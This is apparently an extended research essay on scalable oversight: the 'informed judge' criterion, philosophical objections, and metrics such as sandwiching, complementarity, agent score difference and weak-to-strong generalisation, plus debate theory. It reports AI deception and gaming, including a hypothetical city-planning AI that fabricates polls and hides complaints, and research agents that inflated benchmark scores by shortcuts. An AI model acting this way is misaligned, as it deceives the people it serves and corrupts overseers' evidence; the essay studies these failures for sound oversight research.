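Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. In his best-known example, you would need to know what each first kiss you might have had would be like in order to compare them, but after experiencing one, you can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anybody. The advisor might instead live each possible life in turn, with amnesia between them, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel replies that remembering a life from a very different point of view may be quite unlike living it. The process might also drive the advisor insane, or make ordinary human life look so poor by comparison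 that the advisor would recommend death.

Connie Rosati (1995) reached a similar conclusion by considering character. Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article that people can choose between two flavours of ice cream without becoming different people, but that fully appreciating either a life of sympathetic attention to others or a life of resolute obtuseness takes a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both lives would have no independent personality left with which to prefer one. Rosati also doubted that people would have reason to listen to the advisor. An advisor who understands how tactless remarks hurt someone's friends must have empathy, and a person without empathy may not care what that advisor wants.

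Norlin thinks Rosati doesn't quite show that such an advisor is impossible, and points out that her arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know, rather than everything the person is capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers another of her complaints, that these accounts identify people with their current motives and so can't help them decide what sort of person to be. He counts people's ideals for themselves among their motives. This idea is useful for oversight, because a rater who enjoys flattery but wishes not to be swayed by it could reasonably want the informed judge to follow that wish.

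In an article, crazy88 proposes replacing the single advisor with a parliament made up of versions of the same person who had developed along different paths. The members would vote and trade with one another. Each would live only one life, so amnesia would be unnecessary, but none could compare all the lives from experience. If most of the paths led to madness, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be mad.

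Most of these difficulties are smaller for an informed judge than for an ideal advisor, because the judge only has to understand the reasons for one output. A judge can see that an AI got cinema tickets by hacking without having lived many different lives. The difficulties return when an AI advises someone on whether to have a child, or when its reasons are beyond any human mind. Shah and colleagues, for example, describe AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as having an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any person's. Norlin's remedy is less attractive for such reasons, because if the judge needs to understand only what a human can, the criterion no longer covers the reasons that make superhuman systems hard to oversee.

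### Factual questions and value judgements

The objections apply differently to whether a program contains a back door and to whether a eulogy is too sentimental. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) discusses an analogy by the philosopher David Enoch that explains why. It makes sense to clean a watch and charge its battery, because there is a correct time and a well-kept watch is more likely to show it. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no such reason to maintain it, since any reading would be correct.

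The answer to a factual question doesn't depend on the informed judge. A program, for example, either contains a back door or doesn't. Understanding the AI's reasons and reflecting on them make the judge more likely to get the answer right, and if two informed judges disagree, at least one of them is wrong. It doesn't matter if learning everything the AI knows makes a judge more selfish, as long as the judge still reports honestly. But the worry about superhuman concepts applies in full to factual questions, because a person might not be able to understand the AI's reasons at all.

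For value judgements, there may be no right answer independent of the judge. If a eulogy is too sentimental only because an informed judge would find it so, choosing a different judge can change the right answer. Enoch concluded that people who think values depend on desires have no good reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones. Sobel disagrees, despite his earlier attack on full information. He argues that people who want something because they have a false picture of it do not, in a sense, want the thing as it really is. He compares the informed judge to someone trying to find out which ice cream they like best, who might cleanse their palate between flavours and vary the order of tasting. Both steps give them better information about each flavour, and they can design the test without knowing which flavour will win.

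This seems right, and it justifies much of what the criterion requires. A rater who likes a contract because they have misread a clause should have the clause explained to them, whatever their values are. But Sobel's argument gives no way to choose between two well-informed raters. The experience objection also points to a partial exception to the division between facts and values. What it is like to live with a certain disability is a fact, but a judge may be unable to grasp it without having the disability. The judge needs that fact mainly for value judgements, such as whether the AI was right to recommend an operation.

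Real outputs usually involve both kinds of question. Whether a contract lets the supplier raise its prices is a factual question, or close to one, but whether that risk is worth taking for a lower starting price depends on the client. An overseer who scores the two separately can use almost any competent informed judge for the factual question and needs to choose the judge carefully only for the other.

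### Whether understanding changes the judge

Correcting a judge's beliefs may also change the judge's values. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes a robot with "maximise paperclips" written in one part of its program and its beliefs stored in another. A programmer could give this robot any amount of new information without changing its goal. Carlsmith assumes that in humans, beliefs, values and habits of thought are mixed together, so what changes one may change the others.

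He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or logical errors. An altruist who learns that it would convert them too regards the conversion as brainwashing, but would regard it as an insight after reading the novel. One possible test for brainwashing is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content, as a drug might. But people also become attached to their home towns whatever the towns are like, and few would call that brainwashing. Some harmful ideas might also work because of their content.

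Shemmer describes a person whose fully informed self has a religious conversion. The information permits the conversion but doesn't require it, so another equally rational person with the same information might not convert. If something similar happened to an informed judge, the score would reflect an accident of the judge's psychology as much as the AI's reasons. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, discusses people whose preferences depend on what they choose, such as someone who will prefer being single if they marry and prefer being married if they don't. Their preferences provide no stable standard for whether they should marry, so an AI advising them would lack one too, as would its judge.

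For oversight, a cautious rule would be to accept a change in the judge's verdict if the judge could justify it to the actual overseer. A change based on learning that a clause is unenforceable would easily pass, while one based on converting to a religion that the evidence doesn't require would probably fail. Shemmer proposes a similar constraint on ideal advisors, under which advice must be justifiable, at least in principle, to the person who receives it or to somebody that person has good reason to trust. Otherwise it is an imposition rather than advice. The rule excludes anything valuable that the judge has come to appreciate but can't justify to others, and Shemmer argues that an account of well-being with such limits no longer fits what people ordinarily mean by the term. An overseer may find this loss easier to accept than would a philosopher who is trying to define the good.

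### When to stop reflecting

DeepMind gives the informed judge an unlimited ability to reflect but doesn't specify how much the judge should use. For many outputs, the amount of reflection makes no difference. For example, a judge who learns that an AI took other people's cinema seats will disapprove immediately and still disapprove after a thousand years of reflection.

Carlsmith shows what happens when the verdict doesn't settle. Suppose the right answer is whatever ten copies of you would conclude after a thousand years, with each step approved by another ten copies who have also thought about it for a thousand years. One could ask why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or another level of checking. Carlsmith compares this to a game of naming the largest number. The order of events may matter too, because reading the same two books in a different order could leave someone with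 different values.

More reflection can also make the judge harder to trust. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. The present Carlsmith would rather have happy puppies. The imagined version insists that this would be a terrible mistake but can't explain why in terms the present Carlsmith understands. He therefore can't tell whether the other version has discovered something precious or has become alien to him.

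Carlsmith suggests that people can still treat their idealised selves as advisors and decide how far to defer to each. These selves may disagree about a great deal and still agree that nobody should spend their resources on eating bricks. A commenter on the essay recommends small steps instead of a leap to an ideal self, with people approving each step before taking the next. This approach suits oversight well, because a developer could give raters more time, then better evidence, then the chance to question the AI, and check at each stage whether their verdicts seem to have improved.

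The article by crazy88 adds that an objection to a definition of value may not undermine a method for finding out what people value. A definition has to give a plausible answer in every case, while a method can be useful if it is roughly right. DeepMind's criterion falls between the two. If it is used as a direction for research, the judge can be left somewhat vague. But a developer who claims to have met the criterion is claiming to have matched the judge's score, so that score must be reasonably definite for the outputs in question.

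### An AI that appeals to what people would want

Shah and colleagues describe an AI that helps plan a new city. It gives every neighbourhood the same layout, which it considers optimal, and persuades the city planners to adopt the plan. It also fabricates polls that show popular support and hides negative feedback. The AI knows that most people wouldn't like the plan, but believes it is acting in their interest and that they would agree "if they knew better". Shah and colleagues call this paternalism and count it as misalignment.

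Like the AI's appeal, the criterion prefers a better-informed human's verdict to the one people actually give. In the scenario as written, though, an informed judge with the residents' own values would reject the plan. Shah and colleagues add that the AI knows people would object to it if they had all the relevant information. That is hard to reconcile with the AI's belief that they would agree if they knew better, unless "better" means having different values as well as more facts. Alternatively, the belief may be a convenient one that training rewarded, like the stock-trading AI's belief that its trades are legitimate.

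In a harder version of the case, without that detail, the residents really would come to like the layout if they understood it. The AI would then be right about the layout, which is all that the imaginary residents it appeals to are judging. The informed judge has more to assess, because the judge understands *all* the reasons for the AI's outputs, including why it invented the polls, and someone can like a street plan and still object to being lied to about it.

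This difference depends on the judge's values. A judge who concluded after long reflection that good streets justify false polls would give the AI a high score, and the criterion's two clauses don't rule out such a judge. Shemmer's constraint offers some protection, because the judge would have to be able to justify the deception to someone the residents have reason to trust. The city AI avoids any such test by hiding the complaints.

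DeepMind uses the informed judge as a standard for feedback, and its methods generally keep real people involved in training, evaluation and monitoring. The city AI instead treats its own prediction of people's informed views as permission to overrule them. But an AI successfully trained to do whatever an informed judge would approve may rely on similar predictions. If those predictions are wrong, it could also overrule people on the grounds that they would agree if they were informed.

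Developers therefore need a rule about actual people as well as a standard based on a hypothetical person. Shah and colleagues suggest training AIs to tell users what they are doing, to check before taking important and irreversible actions, and to pause or act conservatively when users react worse than expected. An AI that followed these rules could still argue for identical neighbourhoods, but it would tell the residents and find out whether they agreed. If they still refused after hearing everything, Carlsmith's view would support them, because he thinks people are free to reject what their idealised selves would want, even if there turns out to be only one such self.

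### Three ways to measure the gap

Once a developer has chosen a judge, it is possible to say exactly how far the real feedback is from the standard. Let F(x, y) be the score that the overseer actually gives to output y in response to input x, and let F*(x, y) be the score that the informed judge would give. Both run from 0 to 1. The gap is

g(x, y) = | F(x, y) − F*(x, y) |.

A developer might want this gap to be small in any of three senses:

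- **On average:** the mean of g(x, y) over some collection of outputs is small.
- **On every output:** g(x, y) ≤ ε for every x and y, where ε is some small number.
- **On selected outputs:** the mean of g(x, y) is small over the outputs that the AI produces after training on F.

The average gap between the overseer's scores and the informed judge's can be very misleading. Suppose an AI has 1,000 possible answers to a request. The overseer scores 990 of them exactly as the informed judge would and overrates the other 10 by 0.8, so the average gap is only 10 × 0.8 / 1,000 = 0.008. Suppose also that the best of the 990 scores 0.9 with both, while each of the 10 scores 0.95 with the overseer and would score 0.15 with the informed judge. An AI trained to maximise the overseer's score will learn to give one of the 10. The gap on the selected output is then 0.8, and the AI gives an answer worth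 0.15 when one worth 0.9 was available.

This can happen even if the AI searches imperfectly. Suppose it draws answers at random from the 1,000, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score. Each draw has a 1% chance of being overrated. With n draws, the chance that at least one is overrated is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 draws, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. With 100 draws, the expected gap on the selected answer is about 0.5, even though the overseer's scores haven't changed.

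A small gap on every output does give a guarantee. Let y be the answer with the highest actual score, and y* the answer that the informed judge would score highest. If no gap exceeds ε, then

F*(x, y) ≥ F(x, y) − ε ≥ F(x, y*) − ε ≥ F*(x, y*) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the gap, and the middle step holds because y has the highest actual score. So choosing by the overseer's scores gives an answer within 2ε of the best. If the figure of 0.008 had been a limit on every gap instead of an average, the AI's answer would have been within 0.016 of the best. But nobody can check every possible output of a large model, which is one reason researchers try to prove limits on the errors in a debate.

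Measuring the gap on selected outputs is more practical, but it can miss good answers that the overseer underrates. Suppose the overseer scores the 10 answers at 0.15 when they deserve 0.95. The average gap is again 0.008. The trained AI avoids all 10 and gives the answer worth 0.9, on which the gap is zero. That answer is only 0.05 worse than the best ones, but the loss would be much larger if the other 990 answers were poor. Experts who failed to recognise AlphaGo's Move 37 would have made this kind of error. For safety, overrating is usually worse, because training moves the AI towards overrated outputs and away from underrated ones.

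Some gaps between the overseer's scores and the informed judge's do no harm. If a generous overseer scores every output 0.1 higher than the informed judge would, the ranking of the outputs stays the same, and so does the answer the AI learns to give. The gap would matter if the developer used the scores in another way, for instance to block every output below 0.5.

The choice of judge also limits how small the gap can be. If the informed company lawyer would score the employment contract 0.9 and the informed union lawyer would score it 0.3, any score the overseer gives will differ from one of theirs by at least 0.3, however good the oversight is. The developer has to decide whose judgement the AI should follow, or instruct the AI to point out the disputed clause and let the people concerned settle it.

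## Comparing the criterion with other definitions of successful oversight

Researchers can't look up the score an informed judge would give, so they measure something else when they test oversight methods. Theorists try to limit the judge's error when both debaters play their best strategies. Some researchers estimate how often an overseer would win a game against a stronger AI. Most experiments use one of five other definitions of success. A method can meet one of these definitions and fail another, and none is equivalent to the informed-overseer criterion.

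### Good behaviour from scarce feedback

The oldest of the five definitions, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), concerns the time it takes to give feedback. The paper describes an office-cleaning robot whose designers care about how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Such an inspection takes too long to repeat for every training example, so the robot must learn mostly from signals that are quick to check, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether there is visible dirt on the floor.

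The paper suggests studying this with agents that see their reward on only a small share of attempts, such as a random 10%, while the experimenters score every attempt. Oversight succeeds if the agent learns almost as quickly and reliably as it would if it saw a rating for every attempt. To do that, the agent must learn which easily obtained signals predict the careful rating. It then has a reason not to hide a mess under the rug, because the user's approval no longer predicts a good rating when the mess is only hidden.

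To apply this definition, experimenters need the true reward for every attempt, including those on which the agent never saw it. That is easy in a video game, where the score is the true reward. But the definition treats the careful rating as correct. A user who studies 256 random-looking bits for a few hours still can't tell whether they came from the hash function, so an agent could pass this test by satisfying careful inspectors who are wrong. Conversely, a developer might have perfect feedback on a hundred outputs when the AI needs a million to learn from. The two definitions address different problems, and a developer who can get the informed judge's verdict only occasionally faces both problems.

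Five years later, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argued that people may be unable to tell whether a very capable AI is acting in their interest or deceiving them, so the problem is no longer one of effort. It states the aim from the AI's point of view: "If the designers understood what I was doing, they would approve of it." This is close to the first clause of DeepMind's criterion, but it mentions what the AI does rather than why, and it gives the designers no extra time to reflect.

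### Non-experts matching experts

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of *Eliciting latent knowledge*, proposed a test called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts judge how well the non-experts did only at the end.

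Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model is trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, along with a lot of outdated or false material. The test is whether people with no medical training can get the model to give only sound advice.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version in which participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, small by today's standards. One task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes with a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, while the model had the full text.

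| Share of questions correct | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten percentage points higher than the model alone, and far higher than they did unaided. They learned to trust the model's facts more than its long chains of reasoning. On the exam questions, they often cleared the conversation and asked about each answer separately, which exposed inconsistencies. On the stories, they asked for quotations and checked them.

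Even so, they fell short of the experts on both tasks. The expert figures are rough. The MMLU figure is a guess by the benchmark's creators at how a committee of specialists would do, and the QuALITY figure comes from people who read the stories without a time limit. Participants also had an important advantage over real overseers, because they saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which tactics worked. Bowman and colleagues left out one of the five participants in each group, who had done so well unaided (84% and 89%) that the model could add little.

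The participants' confidence is more worrying than their accuracy. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct. Sandwiching is supposed to produce methods that people can use without experts to check the results, so it matters that these participants often didn't know whether they had succeeded.

Language models have since passed the expert score on MMLU, so a leading model no longer falls between non-experts and experts on that task. The same will happen on one task after another. The sandwiching definition works only while experts outperform the AI or a trusted answer key exists.

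For the same reason, a method can match the experts without meeting the informed-overseer criterion. Beginners who learned to rate Go moves exactly as the experts did would have underrated AlphaGo's Move 37. Sandwiching tests the criterion only where the experts judge as well as someone who understood all of the AI's reasons. A method can also meet the criterion without matching the experts, though this happens less often. The informed judge knows only what the overseer and the AI know. If a doctor also knows that a manufacturer withdrew a drug last week, feedback could match the informed judge's and still be worse than the doctor's. Cotra's design makes this unlikely because it uses tasks for which the model already has most of the knowledge it needs.

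### A team that beats both its members

Experts aren't necessary if the aim is only to do better than a person or an AI could alone. This aim is called complementarity, and Jain and colleagues propose it as a goal for amplified oversight.

The researchers tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models gave to users. Careful human raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. Both an AI and ordinary paid raters then judged the sentences. The AI searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict, repeating this 50 times for each sentence. The researchers took the most common verdict and measured the AI's confidence by the share of usable runs that agreed with it.

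The AI was right 87.7% of the time, the average rater 75.1%, and a majority vote of the raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. When the raters could also see the AI's search results and the evidence it had selected, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

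Raters' accuracy depended on the kind of help they got. Individual raters who saw only the search results and evidence were more accurate than unaided raters when the AI's verdict was right (79.3%, against 71.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were up to 86% accurate when the verdict was right, but less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. A short form of debate, in which raters read one AI-written case for each verdict, made no clear difference either way. Jain and colleagues note that they hadn't trained the AI to argue both sides, and that raters had twice as much text to read as in any other version.

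The gain from 89.3% to 91.3% is probably not all due to the evidence, because some of the assisted raters had practised in earlier rounds. In a later round, more experienced raters scored 82.7% individually without help. When unaided raters judged the difficult sentences, overall accuracy was 90.3%, and the evidence no longer helped significantly. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters worse in this round. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they report the results, so the figures may be slightly too high.

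This kind of teamwork is also limited because the combined system never consulted a person about the 1,638 sentences on which the AI was more confident. The published figures imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of them. Even if the human raters had judged all 280 difficult sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5%. An AI trained on such feedback could learn to make the claims that its AI rater confidently gets wrong.

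Calculating complementarity requires correct labels for every item, and the scores of the person, the AI and the team. But it doesn't measure how far the team is from the best possible feedback. A team that is right 62% of the time shows complementarity if its members are right 55% and 60% of the time, but it is still a poor overseer. A team can also meet the criterion without complementarity. If an AI rater's verdicts matched the informed judge's, using them unchanged would satisfy the criterion, even though the people added nothing.

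### Whether honesty pays

Sandwiching and complementarity are both usually measured by accuracy, which depends partly on how honest the AI is. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with OpenTrust, a deliberately useless method in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore look better than most serious methods that use a weak judge, although it involves no oversight and would fail if the AI began to lie.

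Their alternative is agent score difference, which measures how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. Researchers run the method twice on each question. In one run the AI argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer probability p_T. In the other the AI argues for the false answer, and the judge gives the false answer probability p_F. Then

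agent score difference = log p_T − log p_F.

If a judge believes the honest AI with probability 0.8 and the lying AI with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. Under OpenTrust, both are 1, so the difference is 0 and the AI gains nothing by telling the truth.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school maths problems, each with a plausible wrong answer. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, was the judge, and stronger models argued, some with a calculator. To avoid infinite logarithms, they used a different scoring formula, which simplifies to 2(p_T − p_F) and so can't exceed 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on its format. A judge with no help scored 1.24, and one that read a single argument scored 1.23. The lowest scores, between 0.28 and 0.37, came from consultancy,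 in which the judge questions one AI adviser that may argue for either answer.

Debate did best, but its lead over a judge with no help was small, presumably because GPT-4o-mini could already solve many of the problems. More strikingly, in consultancy, talking to the adviser left the judge much easier to mislead than reading a single argument did. The experiment was small, and the researchers told the models to lie, which may not resemble how a misaligned AI would lie. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest measuring the worst cases as well as the average, since a single piece of vulnerable code could let an AI escape.

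A positive score means that an AI choosing between a true answer and a false one does better on average by being honest. This is much weaker than meeting the criterion. A judge who gives the truth a probability of 0.55 and the falsehood 0.50 gets a positive score, even though an informed judge might have been almost certain. Meeting the criterion does guarantee a positive score when the AI's reasons settle the question, because a judge who matched the informed judge would then believe the truth and reject the falsehood. But when the AI doesn't know the answer either, the informed judge may be unable to tell the two apart, so feedback could meet the criterion with a score of zero.

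### Learning well from flawed feedback

A developer might not need good feedback if the AI can learn the right lesson from bad feedback. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with a small model in place of the human overseer. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they trained a much stronger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers. Its performance is the ceiling, which stands for everything the strong model could do at the task. The gap recovered is

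(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. A student that copies its supervisor recovers none of it.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students almost always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the supervisor was only slightly weaker, and almost nothing when it was very weak. They usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does and is the closest of the three tasks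 to oversight.

Burns and colleagues improved some of these results by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap typically recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but no technique worked on every task.

These experiments also bear on the human simulator, the reporter that learns to say what a person would believe. Students learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker, a student's accuracy at predicting preferences often rose early in training and then fell. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues give two reasons for caution. A large model has probably learned little about the typical errors of a small one, whereas a superhuman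 AI will know a great deal about how people err and may find human errors easier to imitate. The students had also read human-written text that showed human-level performance, which may have made it unusually easy to bring out what they knew, and no such text exists for superhuman performance.

AI agents have since recovered much more of the gap. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also recovered 94% on maths problems and 47% on coding problems that the agents hadn't used to develop it.

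The improvement didn't carry over to a larger model. When the researchers applied one of the agents' best ideas to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise. Some agents also raised their scores without learning anything from the supervisor. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, and told the strong model to choose it. Another ran code to see whether it worked instead of judging it. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but a high score for gap recovered doesn't show where the student's answers came from.

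This definition also differs from the criterion because it scores the trained student, while the supervisor's labels stay as poor as they were at the start. If the student recovers the whole gap, good feedback was unnecessary on that task. Conversely, labels as good as an informed judge's would normally bring a student close to the ceiling, at least on questions like those it trained on.

The same fraction can also describe overseers when researchers replace the supervisor with an unaided judge, the student with an assisted judge, and the ceiling with a better-informed judge. The fraction then measures feedback, but the result depends on which judges they choose.

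### Why DeepMind works on the feedback

Shah and colleagues describe weak-to-strong generalisation as a way to avoid having to improve human oversight. The developer accepts that the feedback is flawed, and changes the model's architecture or training in the hope that the model will still learn what people meant. Their main objection is that nobody has a good theory of how to ensure that such changes make the model generalise as desired. They think debate has better theoretical foundations, and that researchers can study some of its properties before superhuman AI exists. Progress on weak-to-strong generalisation would probably have to come from experiments.

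The theorems of Friedl and colleagues support this view, since feedback on behaviour alone can't rule out an AI that imitates its evaluator. Recent theory of weak-to-strong generalisation doesn't remove the need for good feedback. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the student's error, and concludes that the main limits are the supervisor's own quality and the training objective. The supervisor needs to be accurate and well calibrated. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses how weak labels bring out features that a strong model has already learned, but leaves open whether the training preserves the model's judgement on other tasks.

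Working on the feedback also has a practical advantage, because a developer can examine feedback on the output in question, ask the overseer to justify it, and get a second opinion. If the developer relies on generalisation instead, nobody can check the answers that matter most.

But DeepMind must still rely on generalisation. Shah and colleagues expect amplified oversight to be too expensive to use on every action, so their AIs will also have to behave well in cases where nobody gave them good feedback. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) shows how large this problem can be by training reward models on weak labels for one kind of preference question and testing them on another. With the best training method, these models scored an average of 5.45 points lower than models trained on correct labels for the new questions. Correct labels for the old questions would have removed only 0.23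 points of that difference, and the other 5.22 came from the change in question type. With ordinary training on weak labels, the labels accounted for 1.15 points, still much less than the change in question type.

In that experiment, perfecting the feedback on familiar questions would have helped very little. Good feedback on the new questions, which amplified oversight tries to provide, would have helped much more. But it may not be possible to provide it for every question, particularly when the AI's reasons can't be stated briefly in words. A student might still use such reasons if, as Burns and colleagues assume, a strong model already has the relevant knowledge and the supervisor only has to indicate which task to apply it to. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a related point from the work on latent knowledge, that better human feedback may not be enough without some additional constraint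 on what the AI learns.

DeepMind's preference seems right for a developer who must show that oversight works before relying on it. But the argument for it only supports starting with the feedback. Developers will still have to rely on generalisation for whatever the feedback doesn't cover, and generalisation works better with a better supervisor.

### One experiment scored several ways

Suppose an AI produces reports, and overseers must decide whether each one is sound. A person alone is right 60% of the time and a model alone is right 75% of the time. A person with the model's help is right 82% of the time. An expert would be right 90% of the time and the informed judge 95%. (Only an invented experiment can include the last figure.)

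By the standard of complementarity this is a success, because 82% is better than both 60% and 75%. By the standard of sandwiching it falls short by 8 points, and by the informed-overseer criterion it falls short by 13. The gap recovered, measured from the unaided person to the informed judge, is

(82 − 60) / (95 − 60) = 22/35, or about 63%.

A researcher could also measure the gap to the expert and report that the team recovered 73% of it. But if the starting point is the model's 75%, which the developer could have had without involving anyone, the team recovered only 7 of the 20 points to the informed judge, or 35%. All three figures are correct, so a reported percentage means little without its two reference points.

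The 13-point gap can also understate how often the team's feedback differs from the informed judge's. The team misjudges 18 reports in 100, and the informed judge misjudges 5. If the team also makes all 5 of the informed judge's errors, the two disagree on 13 reports. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on 23.

Agent score difference requires more information, because 82% can hide very different teams. Suppose that Alice, with the model's help, is right about 95% of the reports that the model judges correctly and 43% of those it gets wrong. Bob is right about 85% and 73%. Since the model is right three-quarters of the time, both come out at 82%:

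- Alice: 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.43 = 0.82
- Bob: 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.73 = 0.82

Suppose the model argues for the wrong verdict on every report, and Alice and Bob respond to its lies as they did to its honest mistakes. Alice's accuracy falls to 43%, worse than an unaided person's, while Bob's is still 73%. If these rates also represent how strongly they believe the model, the agent score difference is log 0.95 − log 0.57, or 0.51, for Alice, and log 0.85 − log 0.27, or 1.15, for Bob. Training an AI on Bob's feedback would give it a much stronger incentive to be honest.

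The example can't be scored for scarce feedback or weak-to-strong generalisation until somebody trains an AI on the verdicts. A student trained on them might be right 90% of the time. That would be a good result for the student, but the overseer would still be wrong about 18 reports in 100.

| Definition | What researchers compare | What they must know | Does passing imply the criterion? | Does the criterion imply passing? |
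|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce feedback | An AI with few ratings and one with a rating for every attempt | A careful rating of every attempt | No, because careful raters may not know the AI's reasons | No, because the AI may need more ratings |
| Sandwiching | Assisted non-experts and experts | The experts' verdicts, or an answer key | Only if the experts judge as well as the informed judge | Usually, unless the experts know something that neither the overseer nor the AI does |
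| Complementarity | The team and each of its members | The correct answers | No | Not if one member already matches the informed judge |
| Agent score difference | An AI's score for arguing truthfully and its score for lying | The correct answers, and how the judge responds to arguments for wrong ones | No | Yes, if the informed judge can tell which answer is true |
| Gap recovered from weak labels | A model trained on weak labels and the same model trained on correct ones | The correct answers | No, because it measures the trained model | Usually, on questions like those used in training |

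## Arguing from theory that a debate would meet the criterion

A developer who can't find out the informed judge's score might still prove that some method would match it. Most attempts to prove this concern debate between two copies of an AI. If honesty is always the best strategy in the debate, the judge can reach the right verdict without understanding most of the work.

### The argument and its assumptions

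Suppose an AI called Alice submits a large change to a company's software and claims it works. Bob, a second copy of the same AI, argues that it doesn't.

The argument assumes that Alice and Bob have equal abilities and that Bob sees whatever information Alice used. He can then understand anything she understands, so if she has noticed a bug, he can notice it too. If she doesn't share her working, he may lack a crucial fact, such as the secret string that produced a hash.

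Bob also has a reason to expose any answer that isn't the best Alice could have given, because her loss is his gain. This step assumes that he can locate the flaw, that the judge will find his criticism more convincing than Alice's defence, and that training teaches him to attack. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that the argument depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true in every setting.

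The judge then has only a small question to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate about software might go. Bob says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob disputes a step that uses a software library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to check which version the company runs. This assumes that every such disagreement can be reduced to questions that people can answer and will answer correctly. The judge may never hear reasons that can't be put briefly into words.

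If all of these assumptions hold, Alice can't gain by claiming that broken code works, and the judge should reach the same verdict as an informed judge would. Theorems about debate make some of the assumptions precise and weaken others, but no theorem so far removes them all.

### What a judge with limited time can decide

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The paper replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which means its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists usually treat such computations as feasible.

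If the program answers questions by itself, it can solve the problems in a class called P. If it only checks an answer it is given, it can handle the class NP, which includes very large Sudokus, because a completed grid is easy to check. If it judges a debate in which both sides play perfectly, it can decide every question in PSPACE. These are the questions a computer could answer with a feasible amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time. One of them is who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

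Counting primes is another example. Suppose Alice claims that there are 50,847,535 primes below a billion, which is one too many. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If these two counts add up to her total, at least one of them must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice divides it in two and gives a count for each part. After about 30 rounds a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

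The judge has tested one number instead of a billion. But Bob had to know the correct count for each range, and the theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

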